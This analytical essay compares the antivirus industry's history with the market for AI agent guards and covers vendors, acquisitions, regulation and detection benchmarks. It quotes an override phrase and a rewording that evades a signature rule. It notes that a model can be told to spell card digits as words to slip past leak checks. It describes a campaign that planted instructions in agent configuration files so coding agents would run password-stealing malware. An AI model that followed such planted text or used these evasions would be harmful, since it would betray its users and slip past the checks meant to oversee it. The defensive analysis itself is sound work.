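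A lot of the industry's income depended on how vendors billed customers, which detection tests don't cover. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* describes how new computers often came with a free antivirus trial of 30, 60 or 90 days. If the owner didn't pay when the trial ended, the program kept running but stopped getting updates for new threats.

Microsoft found expired antivirus software on 9.3% of the computers it analysed outside company networks. According to SC Magazine, 2.2% of Windows 8 computers with expired software were infected, compared with 0.6% of those with up-to-date software and 2.4% of those with none. People who let their antivirus lapse may be less careful in other ways, so the lapse may not explain the whole difference. Microsoft also had a free product to promote. Still, the figures suggest that expired software gave its owners very little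 protection while appearing to work.

PC makers also made money from these trials. In an interview quoted in OnMSFT's *Windows 8 antivirus feature will stay dormant* (2012), McAfee said that antivirus revenue made up a large portion of PC makers' profits on PCs. A vendor could therefore win customers by paying to have its product preinstalled on new machines, whether or not it was the best.

Antivirus vendors kept earning money from existing subscribers through automatic renewal. In 2009 Symantec and McAfee agreed to pay New York $375,000 each over charges that they had renewed subscriptions without properly telling customers, according to The Register's *Symantec, McAfee cough up $750,000 on auto-renewals* (2009). They also promised clearer notices and an easy way to opt out. *Anti-virus software*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), records that the same two brands formally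 committed in 2021 to make their renewing contracts easier to understand and leave, and to extend refund rights. The CMA then published principles for the whole industry, warning that customers could end up "locked into contracts they no longer want or need".

### Fake antivirus programs

Some sellers made money without a working product. The company Innovative Marketing and its partners sold programs with names such as Winfixer, Drive Cleaner and Antivirus XP. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that they ran fake scans that reported viruses, spyware and illegal pornography on people's computers, then charged to remove them. More than a million people paid, according to the FTC (2011).

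A federal court halted the scheme in December 2008. One defendant later agreed to give up $8 million. Another, Kristy Ross, fought the case and lost. In 2012 the court ordered her to pay more than $163 million and, as the FTC reported, banned her for life from selling security software. An appeals court upheld the judgment in February 2014.

Fake antivirus scanners are an extreme case of Akerlof's problem, in which buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Genuine scanners also report threats that users can't see and ask for money to deal with them, so ordinary buyers had little way to tell the two apart. The FTC won by showing that the sellers lied about the scans, so it didn't have to measure how much malware the programs caught.

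Companies kept using this method after the case. The FTC later sued two repair companies, Restoro and Reimage, for using fake Windows pop-ups to sell repairs. It says they claimed to find viruses even when there were none. The companies settled, and refunds totaled more than $13.1 million in 2025.

### Avast sells its users' browsing histories

Avast, a Czech company, makes a genuine antivirus program that does well in tests. It gave away a basic version and charged for premium ones, but it also earned money less visibly by selling users' browsing data. The FTC's *Complaint* describes how Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, in 2013 and turned it into a data seller the next year. Avast's antivirus programs and browser extensions collected users' search terms and the address of every page they visited. Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 customers, including advertisers, investment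 firms and data brokers.

Avast said it removed anything that could identify a person, but many of the data sets included a permanent identifier for each browser and a list of every page it had visited, with the exact time and the user's city. Jumpshot agreed to give the advertising group Omnicom every click from half its users in six countries, under a contract worth about $2 million a year that let Omnicom match these users to a data broker's records. People who had paid Avast to remove advertising had their browsing data sold too.

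Avast had meanwhile promised that its browser extension would block "annoying tracking cookies". Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after the FTC demanded information. By then Jumpshot held more than eight petabytes of browsing data going back to 2014.

In February 2024 the FTC announced a settlement that required Avast to pay $16.5 million, delete the data Jumpshot had received and stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. The order became final in June. In December 2025 the FTC sent nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 customers, about $148 each. Because Avast settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

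The penalty was probably smaller than Jumpshot's revenue, which the FTC put at tens of millions of dollars, and it came four years after the sales stopped. The order should deter Avast from resuming the sales, since each violation could cost up to $51,744. It's less clear whether the order would deter another vendor that expected six years of sales before anyone acted.

Detection tests would not have exposed Avast's data sales, because selling data doesn't change what a scanner catches. Buyers of agent guards face a similar risk, since a guard that reads an assistant's mail and prompts may have access to more data than Avast did.

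### Protection bought for the auditor

Companies also buy antivirus software because they are required to. Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), private rules that the card networks enforce through contracts. Under Requirement 5, which covers malware, an assessor checks that anti-malware software is on every system except those the company has found not to be at risk, according to AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*.

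Under requirement 5.2.2, which WithPCI's *5.2.2 The deployed anti-malware solution(s)* reproduces, the software must detect "all known types of malware" and remove, block or contain them. "Types" means categories such as worms and ransomware, not individual samples. The assessor checks this by reading the vendor's documentation and looking at the settings, so a product that catches 60% of ransomware and one that catches 99% can both pass.

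A buyer who only wants to pass has no reason to pay for the better product in the example above, even if they know exactly how good each one is. Anderson noticed that managers similarly often bought products they knew were inferior from well-known suppliers, because nobody would fire them for it if things went wrong.

Compliance can also steer money away from better defences. A shop's till runs only a few programs, so an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved programs, may protect it better than a scanner that looks for bad ones. The PCI Security Standards Council answered in *Can application whitelisting be used to meet PCI DSS Requirement 5?* (2015) that many allowlisting products couldn't detect and remove malware and so did not replace antivirus software. A shop that used an allowlist might therefore have to buy antivirus software as well.

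The council reasoned that known viruses could otherwise spread unnoticed, a fair concern if an allowlist has gaps. There is also a good economic argument for compulsion. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop them from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, banks and cardholders bear much of the cost of stolen card numbers, so a shop left to itself will probably spend too little on security.

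The current rules are more flexible. WithPCI's *5.3.2 The anti-malware solution(s)* shows that a company may use continuous behaviour analysis instead of scans. The standard's "customized" route also lets a company meet the aim of a requirement in its own way. The rule probably does good for a small shop that would otherwise have no protection, but a company with tightly locked-down tills might benefit more from spending the money elsewhere.

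### Microsoft gives basic protection away

Antivirus was a large business when Microsoft began giving it away. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Making Waves With Consumer Security Beta* (2009) put Symantec's yearly antivirus revenue at $2 billion or more and McAfee's at over $700 million. Microsoft's earlier subscription product, OneCare, had failed to catch on. On 29 September 2009, Microsoft released Microsoft Security Essentials free of charge (McDougall, *Microsoft Offers Free Security Essentials*, 2009).

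Users reportedly downloaded Microsoft Security Essentials 1.5 million times in the first week, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft Security Essentials* (2009). In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Free Anti-Malware Product is Out Today*, the head of Symantec's consumer division dismissed the program as a stripped-down OneCare. Some reviewers complained that it had no firewall of its own, though Virus Bulletin thought it unfair to judge a basic free program by the standards of a full suite.

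The bigger change came in 2012, when Microsoft built the same kind of protection into Windows 8 as Windows Defender, so users no longer had to download it. But Defender stayed off while another up-to-date antivirus program was running. When a trial expired, the user got 15 days of reminders before being offered a choice to renew, switch to Defender, pick another product or put off the decision for another week. McAfee believed that Microsoft chose this design mostly because of pressure from PC makers. Help Net Security's *Win8’s AV will kick in after other solutions stop working* also attributes it to Microsoft's wish to stay on good terms with PC makers. If so, Microsoft left some users with expired protection for weeks to preserve its partners' income from renewals.

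### Kaspersky's complaints

Windows 10 led to a more serious dispute. In a 2016 blog post quoted in Thurrott's *Kaspersky Complaint Reopens an Old Antitrust Wound*, Eugene Kaspersky accused Microsoft of using its dominance in operating systems to push Defender on users and hinder independent vendors. His company complained to Russia's competition authority that year. Reuters (2017) reported that in June 2017 the company also complained to the European Commission and the German cartel office, arguing that users were losing both choice and protection.

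One grievance was that Microsoft switched PCs to Defender when their antivirus program wasn't compatible with a new version of Windows. Microsoft's *Partnering with the AV ecosystem to protect our Windows 10 customers* concedes that Windows temporarily disabled parts of some antivirus programs when an update began, then prompted the user to install a newer version of the program. Microsoft said that it did this in partnership with the vendors, that about 95% of Windows 10 PCs already had a compatible program, and that Defender stayed off until the other product stopped protecting the machine.

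Microsoft had a legitimate reason to disable incompatible security programs, because they can crash a computer. But its rivals also had a fair complaint, because Microsoft decided when Windows changed and how long they had to prepare, and it gained a Defender user whenever a rival wasn't ready.

Russia's authority warned Microsoft in June 2017 that the practice was illegal, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft antivirus policy changes under Kaspersky pressure*. In August, Microsoft's *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017) announced four concessions:

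1. Microsoft would work more closely with vendors on compatibility before each major update.
2. Vendors would get more time with the final version of an update before its release.
3. Vendors could use their own alerts to ask customers to renew, both before and after a subscription expired.
4. When a product expired, Windows would show a notice that stayed on the screen until the user renewed or chose another product.

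Kaspersky then dropped its complaints (Meyer, 2017, *Microsoft Dodges Antitrust Threat With Windows 10 Antivirus Tweaks*). The last two concessions were about renewals, which suggests how much renewals mattered to vendors. Microsoft gave up little, since Defender stayed in Windows, free and on by default. Neither the Commission nor the German office had to decide whether bundling it was lawful.

### What outside vendors sold instead

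Once basic protection was free, outside vendors sold consumers bundles that added a password manager, parental controls, identity theft monitoring, or a virtual private network (VPN) to hide browsing from the local network. Symantec bought the identity protection company LifeLock in 2017. Two years later it sold its division for business customers and renamed the rest NortonLifeLock, which merged with Avast in 2022.

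Vendors such as CrowdStrike sold businesses endpoint detection and response, which records activity on every computer so that analysts can investigate an intruder who got past the first defences. Many also supplied the analysts for a fee. This gave vendors something to charge for that Windows didn't include, though they still competed with Microsoft, which sells similar tools to businesses.

The industry therefore survived the free product, though the product made plain malware scanning hard to sell by itself. Scanning is the part of the business that most resembles an agent guard's text classifier.

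### The American ban on Kaspersky

National security rules affected Kaspersky far more than any consumer or competition case did. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's software. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September.

The department argued that Russia could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, or could use the software's access to install malicious programs or hold back updates. Kaspersky denied being a threat and said the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns. It also said it had offered to let outsiders verify its products.

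The department didn't need to show that Kaspersky had done any of this. Inspection could offer only limited reassurance, even about a company with some of the best test scores in the industry, because a vendor can send out different code after an inspector approves it. That September, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's product, UltraAV, which showed how much control a vendor has. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep customers protected and had emailed them about it, but some were alarmed to find a program they had never chosen.

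### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most products need only meet general requirements, but Annex III lists "important" products that face stricter checks. The fourth entry in class I of that list is "software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" (reproduced in *Important products with digital elements*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A 2025 regulation adds technical descriptions of the categories (Springlex, 2025). Whether the entry also covers agent guards is a separate question.

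A class I vendor can assess its own product if it fully applies recognised European standards or uses a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. Vendors have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 2027.

Those requirements concern the product's own security. For instance, a vendor may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. That rule addresses problems like the outdated code Ormandy found in Symantec's engine. A scanner could comply with the rule and still miss most new malware.

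### Did any rule set a minimum detection rate?

| Kind of rule | Example | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection | New York and UK renewal cases; FTC cases against Innovative Marketing and Avast | Billing, false scan results, use of customers' data |
| Competition | Kaspersky's complaints | Microsoft's treatment of rival products |
| National security | US ban on Kaspersky | Which country's government has power over the vendor |
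| Product security | Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in the product itself |
| Private contract | PCI DSS | Whether a company runs anti-malware software and keeps it working |

None of these rules required antivirus programs to catch a minimum share of malware. Consumer law comes close, because a vendor that advertised 99% detection and delivered 50% could face a deception case, but this applies only to vendors that make such claims.

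Private certification set thresholds. The VB100, for example, originally required a product to detect everything on the WildList. Microsoft gave such certificates some force by requiring an outside lab's approval in its partner programme for antivirus vendors. A vendor without that approval could still sell its product, but with less help from Microsoft.

The claim holds for the American and European rules in the table but may not hold elsewhere. China, for example, long required security products to pass tests at an approved laboratory before their makers could sell them.

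A legal minimum detection rate would have kept out programs like Winfixer, but it would have been hard to write. Ten vendors took part in both of AV-Comparatives' 2010 tests. A 90% minimum would have banned all of them under the test with frozen signatures and none under the live test, so the choice of test would have mattered more than the percentage. The law would also have needed a limit on false alarms, and a regulator would have had to keep changing the test samples to stop vendors from preparing for them, as they did for the WildList.

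## 2022–2026: who makes agent guards and how the products changed

The first guards protected chatbots, which could produce bad text but couldn't act. As AI models gained access to company data and then to tools, vendors added checks on the data the models disclosed and the actions they took. Guard makers made this shift in about four years, while antivirus vendors took about two decades to make a similar one, from inspecting files to watching behaviour.

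### Filtering prompts

Malware analysts write many of their signatures with a tool called YARA. In 2022 the security researcher Adam Swanda began Vigil, an open-source project that applied YARA to prompts, according to *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A rule might flag any text in which "ignore" appears a few words before "previous instructions". Such a rule runs quickly and its alerts are easy to explain, but an attacker can avoid it by writing "disregard what you were told earlier".

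Most vendors therefore came to rely on classifiers, which are models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. A classifier can recognise new wording if it is similar enough to the training examples. In this respect, even the early classifiers were more like an antivirus scanner's heuristics than its signatures.

Lakera, a Swiss-American start-up founded in 2021, collected the many examples a classifier needs through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. When the Israeli security company Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, it said Gandalf had supplied more than 80 million attack patterns. It also claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%, but didn't describe the test behind these figures. Gandalf's players are trying to win a game, so their attacks may differ from those that companies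 face. Early antivirus tests had a similar problem with "zoo" viruses.

A prompt filter checks text before it reaches the model. Some filters also check retrieved documents. Microsoft's Prompt Shields does this, according to the Agent Security Index, an online directory of these products. But a filter can't check what the agent does next, and it often lacks the context to tell whether a request is legitimate. For example, "Please send the customer list to this address" is routine when the sales director writes it but an attack when it comes in an email from a stranger.

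### Checking answers for leaks

Vendors next added checks on the model's output. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can remove personal details from answers, and Google's Model Armor looks for sensitive data and malicious web addresses.

To catch card numbers, for example, a guard can look for a run of digits of the right length, then apply the checksum built into every card number, which about nine in ten random numbers fail. If the number passes, the guard replaces it with a placeholder or blocks the answer. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the guard looks only at the data about to leave.

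This works much less well for information without a fixed format. A confidential customer list is a list of names, and a merger plan is a few paragraphs of ordinary business prose. An attacker can also tell the model to write the digits of a card number as words. Output checks miss anything the agent sends through a tool.

### Controlling tools

In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. MCP let users easily add tools written by strangers, some of whom might be attackers.

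Some guards check a tool before the agent can use it. AIR Security, a start-up that came out of stealth in September 2026 with $50 million in funding, checks MCP servers, plugins and "skills" (packaged instructions for a task) for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). This is much like scanning a program before installing it. The guard has to repeat the check whenever the tool's maker changes the tool.

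Other guards check each action just before it happens. *HOL Guard* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source "antivirus for AI agents" that pauses risky commands from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A malware campaign from November 2026 shows why a filter on the user's prompt isn't enough. Bitdefender researchers found 22 malicious links on GitHub. Anton-Aanei explains in *AI Agents Targeted Through Malicious GitHub Repositories* that the attackers used the rules and configuration files that coding agents read to learn about a project. The files were meant to make the agent run hidden malware that steals the developer's passwords and keys. The developer's prompt would be an ordinary request to work on the project. A guard on tool calls would at least have a chance to stop the command that starts the malware.

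Vendors have kept the older checks while adding new ones, just as antivirus makers kept signatures. Lakera's product, now called Check Point AI Guardrails, screens prompts, outputs, tool descriptions, tool calls and tool responses.

### Where the parallel with behaviour detection fails

Antivirus vendors moved from signatures to behaviour detection because criminals were making new files faster than analysts could write signatures. Guard makers made a similar move, from checking prompts to checking tool calls, but for a different reason. They probably changed mostly because the chatbots they were protecting had gained tools, and a chatbot without tools has no actions to watch.

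Microsoft's Dynamic Agent Risk may be the closest thing to behaviour monitoring among agent guards. As Riley (2026) describes it in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, the product gives each agent a risk score based on signals from Microsoft's identity, endpoint, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. An agent with a rising score might first lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval for important actions. Microsoft's software isolates or stops the agent if its score reaches the top of the scale.

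An agent's harmful action can look exactly like its normal work. An antivirus program has good reason to stop a program that encrypts a thousand documents in a row, because few legitimate programs do that. But an AI office assistant might email the customer list to an outside accountant because its user asked, and later email it to a thief because of hidden text in a message. Both emails use the same tool and permissions. The difference is whose instruction the agent was following, which the tool call doesn't record.

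A guard can compare an agent's tool call with the user's request, but a request like "deal with this morning's mail" could justify almost any action. It can forbid all emails to outsiders, but that would make the agent useless to a sales team. A more thorough solution is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this by planning the steps from the user's request alone and tracking where each piece of data came from. Outside vendors can rarely use this approach because it requires rebuilding the agent.

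Agent guards also have less room for error. Antivirus programs can undo some of the changes malware makes, but nobody can take back an email that a thief has read. The guard therefore has to allow or block an action before the agent takes it, with less evidence.

### Antivirus practice inside Cisco's guard

Cisco, the network equipment maker, entered the market in 2024 by buying the start-up Robust Intelligence. The framework that Swanda and his Cisco colleagues published the next year is openly modelled on malware protection. They write that every current detection system can be bypassed under some conditions, so a vendor's best hope is to respond quickly to new attacks. Their system works as follows:

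1. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and gives each a priority score.
2. A language model drafts an analysis of the most urgent ones, and human analysts check and correct it.
3. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, an analyst writes a YARA rule for it. Cisco tests the rule on its stored prompts to see what else it would block, then releases it to customers gradually.
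4. Engineers generate many variations of the attack to train the classifier. This takes longer than writing a rule, but the classifier should then recognise versions that the rule misses.
5. The new classifier first runs in "shadow mode", scoring customers' traffic without blocking anything. If nothing looks wrong, Cisco moves customers to it in stages. The whole release takes days to weeks, and the old version stays available in case of trouble.

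The priority score runs from 0 to 5:

priority = (technique + ½ × model + source credibility + ½ × ease of attack) ÷ 3

"Technique" and "model" rate how much the attack method and the targeted AI models matter. An attack that scores 5 for technique, 4 for model and 4 for ease gets a priority of 4.7 if its source has a credibility of 5, but 3.3 if the source's credibility is 1. Cisco gives research preprints lower credibility because nobody has reviewed them and some are only theoretical. That saves analysts' time, but attackers also read preprints, and an easy attack works even if nobody has reviewed the paper.

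Staged release is a lesson from antivirus outages, and the paper cites CrowdStrike's 2024 outage as an example of what to avoid. The paper also explains why labels on harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate. If a guard should wrongly flag at most one harmless prompt in 1,000, a collection with one wrong label in 100 can't show whether the guard meets that limit.

Cisco runs its prompts through competitors' guards, partly to improve its own labels, a habit carried over from the antivirus industry. Kaspersky's experiment with harmless files showed how this can spread one vendor's mistakes to others. Cisco reduces the risk by combining several sources of labels and having people review the doubtful cases.

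Swanda and colleagues say that use by large companies has validated the system, but they give no detection rates. The system checks text going into and out of a model, so their account is evidence that antivirus methods suit the part of a guard that most resembles a file scanner. It is little evidence that those methods can judge an agent's actions.

### The specialists find buyers

Larger companies have bought many of the start-ups that made the first guards. On 16 September 2025, Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera. That same month F5, an American company that sells software for running and securing applications, agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). Also in 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and SentinelOne bought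 Prompt Security and built it into its main product.

Prices have since risen. In August 2026 the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy two start-ups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, for a reported $495 million in total (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). On 4 December F5 followed its purchase of CalypsoAI, which makes guardrails, with a $700 million deal for Zenity, which specialises in agents (Deutscher, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, 2026). F5 is paying nearly four times as much for Zenity as it paid for CalypsoAI. The two companies may differ in sales and growth, so the gap is only weak evidence that buyers value controlling agents more than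 filtering text.

On 20 November 2026 the Agent Security Index listed 102 tools, 28 of which belonged to a parent company or had been acquired. Ownership is most concentrated among the 17 prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails. Only two of these, from Lasso Security and NeuralTrust, are commercial products of independent specialist companies. Except for Vigil, whose code has not changed since January 2024, the rest come from cloud providers, big technology and security companies, or start-ups that have been acquired.

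Users can stop getting updates to a guard after its maker is acquired. LLM Guard, a free set of scanners from Protect AI, has not been maintained since July 2026, about a year after Palo Alto Networks bought the company. Users can keep running the old code, but without updates it will gradually fall behind attackers, as expired antivirus software did.

But new companies are still entering the market. Lasso raised $30 million in September 2026 and announced a guard, which it says makes each decision in under five milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If that is right, checking every step of a long task would cost much less than using a large language model to judge each one.

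### Antivirus makers enter

Antivirus makers already have software on their customers' computers, so they don't have to persuade those customers to trust a new company. One of them, Bitdefender (2026), announced AI Guardian, its free guard for Macs, on 30 September 2026. The user's policy sets out which tools and files an agent may use and which actions it may take. AI Guardian checks each attempted action against that policy, then allows, flags or blocks it and records the decision.

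AI Guardian is a beta for technical users. It supports only recent versions of Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Sugue's *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (2026). Bitdefender also has a business product that lists the AI assistants and MCP servers on Windows computers and scores the risks in how they are set up, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026). The list helps companies that don't know which agents their employees have installed, but it doesn't stop an attack by itself.

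### Platform owners sell guards too

Microsoft's October 2026 release has many of the same features. Its tools can find 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex, and give each an identity. A feature called Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access it needs for one task and removes that access when the task is over. Microsoft also offers a sandbox, a closed environment for running agents. The monitoring runs outside the sandbox so that a hijacked agent can't switch it off.

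Microsoft includes the new controls in its security system, Project Perception, and its business subscription, Microsoft 365 E7, according to Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). A company that already pays for E7 would have less reason to buy a separate guard, as Windows users had less reason to buy antivirus software once Defender came with Windows.

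Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had argued for such controls nine days earlier. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wants controls to sit outside the model, and he doesn't want any model to check its own work.

If this argument is right, it also counts against buying a guard and an agent from the same company, and Microsoft sells both. In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, Neely (2026) notes that Microsoft profits from the fear its warning creates. He still takes the warning seriously because companies rarely criticize products they have invested billions in.

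Model developers make their own guards. Meta gives away Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall, and Google sells Model Armor. Developers of coding agents also decide when an agent must ask its user for permission. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose hardware-based technology protects sensitive data while an AI system works with it (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026). The technology could help Anthropic reassure companies worried about their data, though it isn't a guard.

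### Access, audits and customers' prompts

Outside vendors depend on agent developers for access. Bitdefender's AI Guardian can block an action by Claude Code only because it can connect to Claude Code and check the action before it runs. If Anthropic changed that connection, Bitdefender would have to update its product, and customers might be unprotected until it did. Antivirus makers depended on Microsoft in the same way for access to the Windows kernel. Guard makers have more alternatives, since a gateway or an endpoint component depends less on the agent's developer, though each misses some actions. Agent developers also have a reason to cooperate, because many large companies won't deploy an agent they can't control.

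Audits influence what vendors build. F5 promoted CalypsoAI partly by saying that its central logs make it easier to comply with the EU's data protection law and AI Act. The product, now called F5 AI Guardrails, offers ready-made settings for several sets of rules, including those for payment cards. Investigators need logs after a break-in, but selling products to help customers pass audits could weaken vendors' incentive to improve detection, as the payment card rules did for antivirus software.

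Vendors also use customers' data to improve their guards. Cisco stores customers' prompts "when allowed" and removes personal information where it can. Real prompts are better training material than attacks from a game, because they show what harmless business text looks like and what real attackers write. But they may also contain contracts, medical details and passwords. Security companies can be tempted to sell data they collect while protecting people, as Avast did. Bitdefender avoids part of this risk by analysing prompts on the user's own computer, but probably learns less from them as a result.

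The need for data favours large vendors. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, a vendor whose guards scan ten million emails a day will see about 1,000 attacks a day, while a start-up that scans 10,000 will see about one. Microsoft, Google and the biggest security companies already handle enough traffic to learn quickly, which may be another reason specialists agree to sell.

### The market in 2030

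Antivirus history suggests that platform owners will absorb the checks that nearly every customer needs. For agents, those checks are filters for prompts and tool responses, simple leak checks and basic tool permissions. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, also expects some kinds of AI security product to become features of larger platforms, according to Zorz's *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026).

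Outside vendors will probably keep the work that spans platforms. They can find all of a company's agents, apply one policy to them, maintain a common log and supply people to investigate incidents. CrowdStrike and others did well with similar services after Microsoft made basic antivirus protection free. The probabilities below are my judgement.

| Forecast for 31 December 2030 | Probability | What would count against it |
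| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer versions of Windows include a free guard, on by default, that can block AI agents' tool calls | 65% | In 2029 Microsoft still offers such controls only to businesses |
| At least two of Amazon, Google and Microsoft screen both prompts and tool responses for injection at no separate charge in their main services for building agents | 70% | They introduce or raise charges for these filters after 2027 |
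| Neither Lasso Security nor NeuralTrust sells guards as an independent company | 65% | Either company lists its shares or buys a large competitor |
| At least three security companies that sell no AI models, operating systems or general cloud services offer guards that can block tool calls by agents from three or more developers | 90% | Agent developers close the connections that outside guards use |

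The main argument against the first three forecasts is that companies using several models may want one neutral guard. F5's announcement quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that companies "must retain independence from any single AI model or hosting provider". F5 had an obvious interest in quoting this, but the reasoning is sound. Without a neutral guard, a company with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to write its policy three times and compare three sets of logs. It might also doubt that a model developer's guard would report that developer's own failures.

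Antivirus makers gained less from being neutral across platforms, because most of their customers' computers ran Windows. If companies keep using several models and clouds, they may keep paying for a neutral filter even when every platform includes its own. A specialist could then grow large and stay independent.

But platform owners' guards already work across models. Amazon's and Google's can screen text for other companies' models, and Microsoft's tools monitor rivals' coding agents. Customers may find that neutral enough, especially if the guard comes with a subscription they already have. The clearest early evidence will be whether Microsoft 365 E7 customers renew their contracts with outside guard vendors.

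## 2024–2026: how well agent guards work and what risks they add

Vendors often advertise detection rates above 95% for their guards, and some outside tests have found rates that high. But a guard can do very well in one test and very badly in another, because results depend heavily on which attacks and harmless texts the tester chose.

### A vendor compares four guards

Li, Li and colleagues (April 2026) compared their own product, DKnownAI Guard, with guards from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. They randomly selected 1,018 items from eight public collections of prompt injections and harmful requests. Every item came labelled as malicious or harmful, but they reviewed each one and decided that 166 posed no real threat. They then sent all 1,018 items to each guard.

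| Guard | Harmful items blocked (of 852) | Detection rate | Harmless items blocked (of 166) | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 96.5% | 16 | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 95.3% | 21 | 12.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 87.2% | 17 | 10.2% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 715 | 83.9% | 24 | 14.5% |

The paper reports false positives through the "true negative rate", the share of harmless items that a guard lets through. DKnownAI Guard's was 90.4%.

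DKnownAI Guard had the highest detection rate and the lowest false positive rate, but it beat Amazon's guard on false positives by a single item. The test included only 166 harmless items, so DKnownAI Guard's long-run false positive rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. In detection, it led Lakera by ten items out of 852, but its lead over Amazon and Microsoft is too large to be chance.

The way the team counted warnings may explain some of the differences. It counted even mild warnings from Microsoft's content filter as blocks, but only high-confidence warnings from Lakera. That could have raised Microsoft's false positive rate, but it can't explain why Microsoft's guard also missed the most attacks.

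Other sellers have also done well in their own tests. NeuralTrust reports that its guard beats Microsoft's by 59 percentage points at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its safety rules. A vendor can get such a result honestly if it trains its product on the kind of attack it later tests. It may also run rival products incorrectly by accident. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares a developer's own guard with dozens of others, concedes that a rival's unexpectedly low score may come from the software the developer wrote to run it. NSS Labs made a similar mistake when it tested CrowdStrike's Falcon with the blocking features turned off.

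### Tests by people with no guard to sell

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including both dedicated guards and general language models asked to judge a text. None of the three researchers works for a guard vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

The best systems did very well on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a dedicated guard, caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. Jailbreaks were much harder. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them, as it did in the test by Li and colleagues, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

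There are two reasons to be cautious about the 81.9%. The harmless prompts were innocent requests written to look like jailbreaks, for example with an elaborate role-play, and a vendor could argue that a guard should flag such prompts whatever the request. The team also appears to have used Lakera's default policy, and Lakera advises testers to use one of its recommended policies because the default is the strictest. But customers who never change the default get its false alarms, as the antivirus labs argued in their dispute with Qihoo.

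*BELLS-O* doesn't cover agents, which mostly read the output of tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on such output. Liu took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulation of office, travel and banking work, and replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, so every output was known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. A second simulation, τ-bench, supplied 675 customer service tasks.

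The table shows six of the detectors. The first column of results uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs. For the other columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test. BIPIA is an older collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

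| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
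| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

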